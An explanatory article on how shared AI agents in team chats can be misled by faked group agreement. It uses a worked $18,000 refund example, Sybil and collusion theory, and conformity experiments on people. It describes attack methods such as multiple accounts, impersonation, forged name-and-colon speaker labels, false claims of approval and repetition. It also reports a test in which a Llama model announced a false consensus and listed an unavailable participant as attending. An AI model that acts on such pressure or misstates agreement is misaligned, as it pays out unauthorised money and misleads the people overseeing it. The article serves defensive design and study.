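# Fake Consensus and Coordinated Pressure on AI Agents in Group Chats

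## How an agent in a team chat is instructed, and how agreement can be faked

A shared agent is an AI agent that sits in a group chat, takes requests from several people and can act through tools. It runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Other software turns some of that text into commands to connected systems, such as opening a ticket, changing a file or sending money. One person gives the instructions in a private chat, but a dozen may give them in a channel on a messaging service such as Slack or Discord, and the agent has to work out from their messages what the group wants and what the rules permit. This makes fake consensus possible, which is an appearance of group agreement that is false or that comes from fewer independent people than it seems to.

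Two launches in the summer of 2026 made shared agents available to any company that uses Slack. On 23 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Tag in beta for business customers. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one Claude per channel that "interacts with everyone". Slack Code followed on 20 August. It brings coding agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel into shared channels on any Slack plan, as Nuñez reported in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (2026).

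Suppose a channel has 12 members and an agent that handles customer refunds. The agent can refund up to $500 on its own, and four named people can approve larger amounts. Three other members then post that everyone has agreed to refund a customer $18,000 and that finance has signed off. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the other nine members agreed and whether any of the four approvers approved this amount. The agent's only evidence is the three messages, which cite approval from a department when the rule requires it from one of four named people.

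### From a typed message to a refund

On its way to the refund system, a member's request first passes through Slack, which identifies the sender precisely. When someone tags an agent, Slack sends the agent's software a short record of the event. The example that Slack publishes for developers contains the sender's account ID (U061F7AUR), the text, the channel and the time, but not the display name that colleagues see next to a message. Slack assigns the ID, but members can set their own display names, and two members can have the same one. Slack's *The one about usernames* (2017) warned developers about this, added that channels shared between workspaces may hold several people with the same name, and told developers to rely on the ID.

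Next the software builds the model's input, which typically contains the developer's standing instructions, part of the conversation and a description of the available tools. This text is the model's only view of the channel. According to Slack's *Developing an agent*, the developer can fetch the earlier messages in a thread and choose which to include.

Information about who sent each message can be lost before it reaches the model. The sample code in Slack's *Using the Assistant class* fetches up to ten messages from a thread and labels each one "user" if a person wrote it and "assistant" if a bot did. It passes on only the labeled text and drops the account ID that came with the event. This does no harm in the one-to-one conversations Slack wrote the sample for, since only one human is speaking. If the same code were used in an agent for a 12-person channel, everyone's messages would appear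 to come from one user, and messages from another company's bot would appear to be the agent's own.

The model uses this input to produce either a reply, which the software posts in the thread, or a tool call, a structured request such as "refund this customer $18,000", which the software carries out. The software can then add the result to the input for another round. A careful developer puts a permission gate between the tool call and the refund system. This gate is a check outside the language model that allows or blocks actions under fixed rules. Without it, whether three messages lead to a refund depends only on how the model interprets the thread.

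In Claude Tag, several people can direct the same task. A member starts a task by tagging Claude, and anyone in the channel can then redirect the work by replying in the thread, without a tag. In Anthropic's published walkthrough, Jordan asks for the state of a product launch. Four minutes later, Sam tells the agent to add some vendor quotes, and it does. An administrator sets the agent's access for the channel, and Anthropic explains that by default everyone who asks there gets the same access, so a newcomer can have the agent use the same tools as a manager can.

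A later feature lets the agent start work without being asked. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* gives an example in which one engineer posts a hypothesis and another posts evidence. The agent reads the two messages together and opens an investigation, though neither engineer tagged it. A helpful colleague might do the same, but a task can now come from several people's remarks without any one of them having asked for it, and it may later be impossible to trace the request to one person.

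The agent may also see only part of the discussion. Anthropic notes that when someone tags Claude partway through a thread, Claude sees a window of the messages, not the whole thread. In a long argument, it could miss an early objection but see three recent endorsements. A member also can't withdraw an endorsement by deleting it, because the agent keeps the version it has already read. The member has to post a correction. Documentation like this can show which messages reach a model, but not how the model will weigh them when three people push the same way.

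### Why speakers blur together

Language models learn from conversations divided into roles. A system role holds the developer's instructions, a user role holds what the human typed, and an assistant role holds the model's replies. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) compares three ways of fitting a group into these roles.

| Format | Roles in the model's input | How the model can tell who is speaking |
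|---|---|---|
| Single user | System, user, assistant | It cannot: all human text appears to come from one unnamed person |
| Several users, serialised | System, user, assistant | Names inside the text of the user message |
| Several users, native | System, a separate role for each user, assistant | The role itself, which sits outside the text |

A group chat calls for the native format, but none of the model interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested supported it, so they had to write all the speakers into one user message. They tried three styles of label: a phrase with "says", a name followed by a colon, and XML tags, which mark where each person's words begin and end.

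Labels of this kind are better than none, but they are still text, so members can forge them. If the software marks speakers with a name and a colon, a member can type a colleague's name, a colon and the word "approved" on a new line of an ordinary message, and that line will look like it came from the colleague. A developer can guard against this by stripping or rewriting anything in a message that resembles a label. Native roles would be a cleaner solution, since only the software could write them. But a separate role for each account would not show whether one person was behind two accounts, or whether an account's owner had any authority over refunds.

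According to Yang and colleagues, training adds to the difficulty. Developers fine-tune models on examples in which every instruction comes from one user role, then usually adjust them towards a single score for answer quality. Neither step gives the model a rule for what to do when two people want different things, so the researchers suggest that it may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often. They expect this effect but did not measure it separately. If they are right, someone with no technical skill could influence a shared agent by posting assertively and often.

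### Five ways to fake agreement

One person can fake agreement alone by using several accounts. For example, a member of the refund channel could open two more accounts and post in favour from all three. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many identities in order to count as many parties. Comparing account IDs does not expose it, because the three IDs are different. The attack depends on getting extra accounts, which is hard when an employer issues one to each employee but easy on a public server where anyone can register. A well-known theorem shows that there are limits to how far any system can rule out the attack unless a trusted authority vouches for identities.

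An impersonator can fake agreement with a single account by posing as someone whose approval counts. For example, someone might copy a finance manager's display name and photograph and post "approved". In this case the account ID can reveal the impostor, but only if the software checks it against a list of approvers. An agent that receives only display names cannot tell the two apart. An impostor who has broken into the manager's real account is harder to catch because the ID matches too.

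In collusion, real colleagues privately agree to tell the agent the same story. Suppose three of them, each logged in to their own account, say that the other nine agreed and that finance approved. Every identity check correctly passes, because all three are who they claim to be. But their claims are false, and they also give the agent the false impression that they reached the same view separately.

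A member can also claim that an agreement was made elsewhere, for example by writing that the team settled the refund on a call that morning. The agent was not on the call, and a screenshot or forwarded email is little better as evidence because the same member supplies it. Yang and colleagues tested a similar attack, in which a simulated user claims an authorisation that the user does not have. Claims of agreement made elsewhere are the hardest form to treat as an attack, because people at work make such reports truthfully all the time, and some of the false ones are honest mistakes by a person who took a vague "sounds fine" for a decision.

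Finally, repetition can look like agreement among several people. One member may post the same claim four times in slightly different words. If the software drops the speakers' names, the agent can't distinguish this from four people each posting once. Or three members may pass on what a fourth told them, each believing it. No one has lied in this case, but the consensus is still fake because the agreement has a single origin and there are fewer independent judgements than there appear to be.

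An agent's memory can preserve a repeated claim of agreement. Claude Tag saves notes as it works, and Anthropic lists "decisions the channel made" as an example of what it saves. If a claimed agreement ends up in those notes, the agent could present it as settled fact in another thread weeks later. Members can ask the agent what it remembers and correct it, but someone first has to suspect that the note exists.

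The three messages about the $18,000 fit nearly all of these. They could come from one person with three accounts, three people with a plan, or three people who heard the same rumour from a colleague. The wording might be identical in each case, so the agent can't tell which it is by reading the thread more closely. But it could find out whether the payment is approved by asking one of the four approvers through a channel that the three members don't control.

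### Honest disagreement and real decisions

An agent that treated all agreement as faked would be useless to the people it works for. If seven members genuinely want to refund a customer, two object and three stay silent, the agent should report that split rather than say that "the team" wants a refund. Coordinated pressure means several people or accounts acting together to move the agent towards an action or belief, and it doesn't always involve deception. Three members who argue for the refund under their own names, speaking only for themselves, may be applying such pressure openly.

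If one of the four approvers authorises this refund, for this customer and this amount, from their own account, the agent should pay it. Declining or delaying a properly authorised request is a false refusal, and here it would leave a customer waiting for their money. Some decisions don't need an approver. If the members are free to choose which day the agent posts its weekly summary, for example, a simple majority in the channel is enough authority for the agent to act.

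Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates what a group wants from what it has the power to order. Each user *i* has a utility Uᵢ, a number for how well an action serves that person, and a weight wᵢ, which someone outside the conversation sets. The agent looks for the action with the highest total, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, within a feasible set, which contains only the actions that an explicit policy permits, given who holds authority and who may see what.

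In the refund channel, the members' wishes count toward the sum, while the $500 limit and the list of four approvers determine the feasible set. Support from twelve enthusiastic members can raise the sum, but an unapproved $18,000 refund remains outside the feasible set. In the three members' message, "Everyone agreed" inflates the sum. "Finance signed off" is more dangerous, because an agent that accepts it will treat a forbidden payment as permitted. The formula works only if the agent knows who its users are and which policy applies to them, and a deceiver tries to confuse the agent about both.

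Sometimes an agent invents agreement without anyone lying to it or pressuring it. In one of the meeting-scheduling tests that Yang and colleagues ran, the model Llama-3-70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to a group of six. Four accepted. Oliver asked for a later time that day, and Rupert, whose attendance was required, said that 10:30 was impossible because of critical system maintenance. The model announced a consensus, told Rupert that the time worked for him too, and filed a schedule that listed all six as attending. This is a single transcript, chosen by the researchers to illustrate a failure. Another language model played all six people, and Llama-3-70B is old by the standards of 2026.

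## What agreement proves: independence, collusion and Sybil attacks

When three members of the refund channel write that everyone has agreed and finance has signed off, the agent has to determine whether that is true and whether it may pay. Their agreement can be evidence that the claim is true, because people who say the same thing are often right. But members who are not among the four approvers cannot authorize the payment, even if eight of them agree.

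When one of the four approvers writes "approved" from their own account, that message permits the refund. Another member who writes "finance approved" is only reporting an approval, and the report may be false. A hundred such reports could make the agent nearly certain that an approval exists, but if there is none, the refund is still forbidden. A majority can decide some things, such as the day of the weekly summary, because a rule makes its votes count.

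Voting theorists make the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the theorems' perspective "epistemic rather than procedural". The theorems concern how often a group gets the correct answer, not whether it had any right to decide.

### What three reports are worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose that before reading the thread, the agent puts the chance that finance approved at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each member says yes with probability 0.8 if finance did approve and 0.2 if it did not. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 4, and each independent yes multiplies the odds by that ratio:

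1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9 ≈ 7.1

Odds of 7.1 to 1 are a probability of about 88%. All these inputs are invented, but the way they combine is general.

Now suppose that when finance did not approve, there is a 5% chance that the three have colluded and all say yes. Otherwise they report independently, as before. The probability of three false yeses is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³ = 0.0576, about seven times what it was without collusion. The probability of three true yeses is still 0.8³ = 0.512. The combined likelihood ratio drops from 64 to about 8.9, and the chance that finance approved drops from 88% to about 50%.

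More voices do not repair this. For *n* members who all say yes, the likelihood ratio is

0.8ⁿ / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ)

The top is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the bottom never falls below 0.05. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, which caps the odds at 20 to 9 and the chance at about 69%. That cap would hold even if a real approval always led every member to say yes. With members who miss a real approval one time in five, the agent never gets close to it:

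| Members asked, all saying yes | Chance that finance approved, if all report independently | Chance if a false claim has a 5% chance of being coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 27% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 42% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 19% |

The last column peaks at three and then falls because, past a certain point, unanimity is better evidence of collusion than of a real approval. Ten honest members of this kind would all say yes to a real approval only about 11% of the time, while ten colluders would do so every time.

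In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. They took error rates from an experiment with eyewitnesses and assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased. In those line-ups, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, confidence in guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this to a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty.

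Colluders can choose when to act, whereas a line-up is biased by accident. Gunn and colleagues discuss this problem in another example, testing numbers for primality in cryptography. An adversary can submit the composite number most likely to pass as prime, which makes average error rates too optimistic. Likewise, the 5% in the refund example might be about right across all the refunds people discuss in the channel but far too low for the one worth $18,000.

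The calculation also overstates the evidence by assuming that the agent chose which three members to ask, when in the thread they volunteered. Suppose that nobody is colluding, but members who would say no keep quiet, and the agent stops reading at the third yes. If finance did not approve, there is still a 44% chance that at least three of the 12 members wrongly believe it did. Three yeses then raise the chance of a real approval from 10% to only about 20%.

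### Condorcet's theorem and the shared source

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 90% of the time, and in a group of eleven about 99%.

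Independence requires more than a lack of communication. Two people who have never spoken can still make the same mistake if both read the same misleading email. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to treat votes as statistically independent merely because no voter influenced another. Shared evidence, shared assumptions and even a noisy room make people more likely to be wrong at the same time.

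A partial repair is to take the shared evidence as fixed and ask whether the voters are independent given that evidence. But the theorem also requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong. If the shared email is misleading, people who rely on it fail that condition, and adding voters makes the majority worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore assumed only that voters face helpful evidence more often than misleading evidence. They proved that large crowds still do better than small ones but stay fallible. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

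In the refund channel, the number of speakers matters less than the number of separate sources they could have heard about an approval from. If one member spoke to the finance manager, another saw the entry in the payment system and a third read the signed form, their three reports may count for nearly the full 88%. If all three are faithfully repeating one colleague, they count as one report, or 31%. The agent could find out which case applies by asking each member how they know.

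Even the repaired theorems require that votes not influence one another. A chat thread fails this condition too, because members read earlier posts before writing their own. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, measured the effect on groups of AI agents. Ten agents, all running on the same language model, discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every other agent for its answer. Across six models, 0.6% of these agents ended on the false answer when nobody was pushing it, 44.8% when one agent was and 60.5% when three were.

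Huang and colleagues also paired the attacker with a single honest agent. On the same questions, 45.6% of the lone agents ended on the false answer, against 39.3% of the honest agents in groups of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding eight honest peers gave almost no protection, as one would expect when agents share a model and read the same thread. The experiment shows that the number of agents who agree can be weak evidence when they depend on one another. However, it tested language models answering trivia, with no tools or people, so the percentages do not carry over to decisions about refunds.

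### Douceur's result

All of this assumes that three accounts belong to three different people, but in a Sybil attack one attacker controls several accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) concludes that a computer on a network can't, in practice, rule this out on its own.

The paper deliberately assumes conditions that favor the defender. Every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography lets any two parties talk privately once they have acknowledged each other. The defending computer lacks only outside knowledge of the other participants. It has no direct cable to anyone, because a cable would identify whoever was at the other end, so it knows strangers only through their messages. Each honest participant presents one identity, while dishonest participants may present as many as they can get accepted.

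In this setting, two strangers can show directly that they are different parties only by performing some task that one party could not perform alone. The computer might send each identity a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a minute, and admit those that answer in time. Douceur proves four limits on schemes of this kind:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. A machine eight times as fast as the slowest laptop solves eight puzzles in the time allowed for one.
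- The computer has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker solves a puzzle for one identity, then reuses the same machine for the next, and can go on without limit.
- If the word of *q* existing members is enough to admit a newcomer, *q* colluders can admit any number of fakes. Fewer will do if they have enough computing power to pose as *q*.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a new face to each group of *q* testers. With 100 honest members and *q* = 5, that makes 20 identities.

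To escape all four, participants would need nearly equal resources, every member would have to test all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of wrongdoers in the whole system. Douceur judged that no large system could meet those conditions. The proofs are a few lines each, but they don't establish this judgement, which is an empirical claim. It is still a strong one, given how much computers differ in power.

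A trusted issuer changes the outcome because the defender no longer has to work out from messages which participants are distinct. The issuer has checked them by other means and given each of them one identity. Douceur warns that systems may depend on an issuer without their designers noticing. One file-storage system of the time built its identities partly from internet addresses, so it relied on the body that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for a newer kind of address would have undermined the system without any change to its code. An agent that counts everyone with a company email address as a colleague similarly depends on whoever issues those addresses.

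### Four defences and how each fails

Certified identity applies Douceur's result directly and, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. The survey also notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person gets exactly one certificate. In practice someone has to do this by hand or in person, and then find and cancel lost or stolen certificates. Relying on a trusted issuer also concentrates the risk. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that an attacker who takes over the issuer can have it vouch for an AI agent whose underlying model has been secretly swapped.

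Open systems with no issuer usually tie influence to resources instead. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes how a participant's weight depends on computing work in Bitcoin, and in Ethereum on money that the participant deposits and can lose for misbehaving. An attacker therefore gains no influence by adding accounts without adding resources. Rich participants still have more influence than poor ones, which may be tolerable in a currency but would make little sense for deciding who gets a refund.

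The kind of resource each participant must supply matters as well as the amount. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, define C(s, T) as the least an attacker must spend to keep up the influence of *s* separate participants over *T* periods. They prove that C(s, T) grows more slowly than s × T if the resource can be divided, transferred and reused, as mining hardware and money can, because the attacker can buy it once and keep the influence. A Bitcoin mining pool under one operator may also appear as thousands of separate miners, and the four largest pools have routinely held more than half of the network's computing power. C(s, T) grows as fast as s × T only when each participant needs a separate channel in every period and the channel's output can't be stored or transferred. A person's live attention comes close to meeting these conditions, so requiring a fresh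 answer from each member every time makes it harder to fake many members than charging a one-off sign-up fee does.

A third family of defences is based on who knows whom. The assumption is that an attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another, but can persuade only a few real people to befriend them. The fakes should then form a cluster with few links to the rest of the network. An algorithm that starts at a trusted account and follows random links for a while should seldom reach that cluster. This works if the honest part of the network is well connected and the fakes stay clustered.

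In a simpler attack on the Chinese social network RenRen, fake accounts each befriended many real users but rarely befriended one another. In *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues simulated that attack on a network of 63,392 Facebook users and measured how often five such detection algorithms ranked a random honest account above a random fake one. The algorithms scored between 0.34 and 0.49, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A crude rule did much better on RenRen itself. It flagged any account that had fewer than half of its friend requests accepted and whose friends hardly knew each other, and it caught more than 98% of the fakes while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.5% of users. But Alvisi and colleagues expect a slightly cleverer attacker to beat this rule by having the fakes befriend one another as well.

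Proof of personhood tries to establish that each account belongs to a different person, without necessarily revealing who that person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) presents such credentials as a privacy-preserving way to tell who is real online. Existing schemes scan a part of the body, require introductions from verified members or hold events that people attend in person, but *TwoStepDemocracy* notes that they are not yet widely used. Maleki and colleagues add that the guarantee fails if people can sell or share a credential, or let software use it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that the schemes do not carry over to AI agents, because an agent has no body to show that it is unique and copying one costs almost nothing.

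Even a perfect version of any of these would establish only that three accounts are three people, and colluders pass that test.

### Traitors among the generals

Computer scientists have a famous result about groups that contain liars, and it is tempting to apply it here. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. With messages that a go-between can misreport, this is possible only if

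n ≥ 3f + 1

where *n* is the number of generals, including the commander, and *f* is the largest number of traitors the group has to withstand.

Suppose one of three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which, because the messages are the same in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to obey the order to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack whenever these messages arrive. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

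A fourth general solves the problem, because each of the three lieutenants can then compare what all three heard and follow the majority. The impossibility result for larger groups is proved by contradiction. If some method let 3*f* generals withstand *f* traitors, three generals could use it to withstand one traitor by each simulating *f* of them, which is impossible.

A channel of 12 satisfies the formula with *f* = 3, but that doesn't mean an agent there can safely follow the majority whenever no more than three members are lying. The problem names the commander at the start and gives no way to decide who should be one. It also assumes that every receiver knows who sent each message, which impersonators try to prevent. Because *f* counts identities, one person with four accounts exceeds the limit. Most importantly, the result guarantees consistency, not that an order is a good one. If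 a treacherous commander orders an $18,000 refund and every loyal lieutenant pays it, both conditions hold. A single agent reading a single thread has nobody to be consistent with. The bound becomes relevant when several servers have to keep the same record of who approved what, even though some of them may be faulty.

The paper's result on signed messages applies better to group chats. Lamport and colleagues show that if generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the loyal ones can agree however many traitors there are. A colleague can type "Finance signed off" when finance hasn't. If finance signs the approval itself, anybody can forward it and the agent's software can check the signature. The signature shows who approved, but the agent still needs a list of the people whose approval counts.

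### What changes inside a company

An employer that issues the accounts in its team chat is a trusted issuer in Douceur's sense. To appear as 40 employees, an attacker would have to get 40 false entries into the staff directory. But the refund example needs only three voices, which an attacker can get in several ways.

If any employee can invite an outside contractor into a channel as a guest, only one existing member has to vouch for each newcomer (*q* = 1 in Douceur's third limit), and one dishonest employee could bring in several guest accounts that they control. In a channel shared with another company, that company issues its own accounts. The company using the agent then relies on identity checks it may never have seen, and the other company may be slow to close the accounts of people who have left.

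Stolen accounts also let one person pose as several, since someone with their own account and a colleague's password can post as two people. Much of the work on identity for AI agents does not address this problem. Ramil and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude the theft of employees' credentials.

Bots weaken the rule of one account per person, because one employee may run several bots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent could create a false consensus in any process that counts agents, either by registering repeatedly in an identity system or by taking control of other agents and speaking through them. If a person, an invoicing bot and a support bot all report that finance has approved, but both bots relied on a note that person wrote, the three reports have only one source. A developer can handle this by counting a bot's message as its owner's,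 or by not counting it at all.

No issuer can screen out colluding staff, so identity checks can at best make the other kinds of coordination rarer. Suppose they cut the chance that a false claim is coordinated from 5% to 1%. Three voices would then raise the chance that finance approved to 76% instead of 50%, and the ceiling would be about 92% instead of 69%. An agent that paid at 76% would send $18,000 without approval in about one case in four.

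## Experiments on people: majorities, repeated claims and false authority

Bayes' rule shows how much weight three agreeing voices deserve, and psychologists have run experiments since the 1950s to find out how much weight people actually give them. None of the studies below involved an AI agent, but the experimenters usually had to fake a consensus to study its effect, so some of their set-ups closely resemble the attacks on the refund channel.

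### Asch's line experiments

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) asked a group of male college students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. They answered aloud in turn. All but one of them were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The remaining student sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first.

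Students who judged the lines alone were wrong 0.7% of the time. The 123 who faced a unanimous majority were wrong 36.8% of the time. That figure is the share of answers that were wrong, not the share of students who gave in. Of the 123, 29 never gave in, six gave in on all 12 trials, and the median student gave in on three. Later summaries often give a slightly lower number. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), an article for *Scientific American*, also reports 31.8% for a separate series with three opponents, which may be one source of the confusion.

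The rest of the group was colluding, but few students suspected it, and Asch left those who did out of the results. In interviews afterwards, many students who had gone along with the majority said they had doubted its judgment at the time, suspecting that the others were following the first speaker like sheep or had fallen for an optical illusion.

### Majority size and the lone dissenter

Asch then varied the number of opponents. A single opponent had almost no effect. Two produced errors on 13.6% of trials and three on 31.8%, while larger majorities, of up to 15, added little. If these results carried over to AI agents, an attacker's three accounts would be nearly as effective as a larger group.

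Asch's figures on majority size are less reliable than their fame suggests. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found that Asch's reports are inconsistent about which sizes he tested. The largest majority is 16 in one report and 10 to 15 in another, and results for a majority of eight appear in the 1951 report but not the 1955 one. Bond therefore pooled 125 experiments that used the same line task. On the fitted line for people who answered aloud in front of the majority, adding ten people to the majority would raise conformity by about half a standard deviation, compared with about one standard deviation for the average effect of facing a majority at all.

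In another common set-up, which is closer to a chat channel than a classroom is, people sit in separate booths and see one another's answers on a panel. Majority size again made little difference if participants believed that the others would see their answers. It mattered more when they answered privately, though only ten experiments tested this. Apart from Asch's, no experiment in Bond's sample used a majority larger than nine, so it is not known how 40 agreeing accounts would affect a person.

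Unanimity mattered far more than the size of the majority. Asch found that students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave the right answer. Dissenters who gave a wrong answer also reduced errors. In one version, a confederate picked a line even further from the truth than the majority's choice, and errors fell to 9%. A dissenter who was wrong by less than the majority cut errors by only about a third.

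In another version, a partner answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 students stayed completely independent during them. When the partner then joined the majority, the students lost this protection and began to give in about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

If language models behave similarly, an attacker would gain more by silencing one objector than by adding a fifth supporter. The objection could also fall outside the part of the thread the agent sees. A developer can test whether an objection affects a model by giving it the same thread with and without the objection.

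### Later replications, and answers that matter

Later studies have reproduced Asch's effect, though its size varies. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications, and a decline in conformity in American studies since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants, each of whom faced five confederates. The error rate was 33%, and paying participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25%.

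Franzen and Mader also asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The share of participants who said that trade unions should have more power was 72% when the confederates said so and 29% when the confederates said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Every group in this comparison was pushed one way or the other, so a push in one direction accounts for only part of the gap.

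The Bern participants did not know the confederates, but people in a team chat usually know one another, which may strengthen the pressure to conform. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from outside it.

Higher stakes do not reliably protect people from conforming. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman in which 90 participants answered questions as eyewitnesses after two confederates had given the same wrong answer. A cash prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right and is unsure of the answer has good reason to rely on others.

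An agent deciding on the $18,000 refund is in the same position as the people given the hard task. Asch's students could see the lines, but the agent can't see whether finance approved the refund unless it can query the payment system or ask an approver. Telling the agent that the decision is important might make it rely more on the three members. Giving it a way to check would make the task easy.

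### Wanting to be right and wanting to fit in

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people may follow a group. Informational influence is pressure "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", as when a student decides that the others must have better eyesight. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, for instance to win their approval or avoid their ridicule. A student under this pressure may see the right answer but say the wrong one.

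To tell the two apart, Deutsch and Gerard ran the line task with 101 students at New York University. Each student faced a majority of three that gave false answers on 24 trials. In a face-to-face version, the students made an average of 7.1 errors. In another version, they sat behind partitions and watched lights that supposedly showed three other participants' answers, but a single hidden accomplice controlled all the lights. These students still made an average of 5.9 errors.

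The version with lights was a small Sybil attack, with one operator posing as three people, and it worked almost as well as three actors in the room. The fall in errors from 7.1 to 5.9 fits the idea of normative influence, since people behind partitions cannot see each other's disapproval. But informational influence did not explain all the remaining errors, because some students had not realized that their answers were anonymous.

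Deutsch and Gerard told another set of students behind partitions that the five most accurate groups would win theater tickets. Every error counted against the group, so each student had a reason to ignore the others' mistakes. But errors rose to an average of 12.5 per student, more than half of the trials. Seven of the 15 students said, unprompted, that they had felt an obligation to the group.

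Having students write down their own answers before seeing anyone else's worked much better. Average errors fell to between 1.4 and 2.5, even when students knew they would keep the paper and throw it away. Writing on an erasable pad that nobody else would see helped less, which led Deutsch and Gerard to suspect that students had treated the paper as a public commitment.

The closest equivalent for a shared agent would be to look up the approval and record the result before reading what the members say about it. This might work because the agent would have its own evidence to weigh against the members' claims, rather than because of pride or a desire to be consistent.

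### Counting voices

People respond to signs that several speakers reached their views separately. In experiments from 1977, viewers watched a videotape of speakers arguing for the same position. As Wilder recounts in *Homogeneity of Jurors* (1978), the same six speakers, making the same arguments, had the most influence when the experimenter presented them as three groups of two, less as two groups of three, and the least as a single group of six.

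Wilder then tested the idea on juries by having 144 students listen to a tape of eight jurors who all blamed a mother for an accident in which a vaporizer burned her child. Some students heard that the jurors were all of one race and did the same kind of work. Others heard that they came from two or four such categories. On a 12-point scale of the mother's responsibility, ratings averaged 7.1 to 7.6 for one category, 8.6 to 9.1 for two, and 9.8 for four. Students also rated the more varied juries as more independent.

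The students were right to care about independence, but they judged it by labels unrelated to whether the jurors had influenced one another. Colluders could exploit the same habit. One member each from sales, support and legal would look more independent than three from support, even if they had made their plan together.

People also have trouble treating repeated statements by one person as a single opinion. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) had students read statements of an opinion and estimate what share of a larger group agreed with it. Some students read a single statement, while others read three by the same person.

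| Group whose opinion students estimated | After one statement | After three by the same person | After three by different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey homeowners, on preserving open land | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Invented Belgian party, with one email pasted three times | 38% | 44% | Not tested |
| Invented Belgian party, with one argument reworded twice | 43% | 63% | Not tested |
| Republican Party, with one argument reworded twice | 43% | 39% | Not tested |

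In the New Jersey experiment, a man who repeated himself raised the estimate about 60% as much as two additional speakers did. Weaver and colleagues write that one person's repetition was on average 90% as influential as three people, but they seem to be comparing the ratings themselves, not the increase from the rating after a single statement. By that measure, even one comment from one man would be 79% as influential as three people.

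The effect remained when Weaver and colleagues counted only the students who correctly recalled how many people had spoken, so poor memory does not explain it. In the experiment with the pasted email, repetition raised students' estimates even though most knew they were reading identical copies. Weaver and colleagues attribute this to familiarity: an opinion people have just encountered several times comes to mind easily, and they mistake that ease for a sign that many others hold it.

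In one of these experiments, participants made a decision on a group's behalf, much as a shared agent has to. Sixty students played consultants advising the music company Napster on whether to hire a chief executive from outside. Their willingness to recommend an outside hire averaged 3.45 on a seven-point scale after one employee had argued for it once. It averaged 4.55 both when three employees had each made one argument and when a single employee had made all three.

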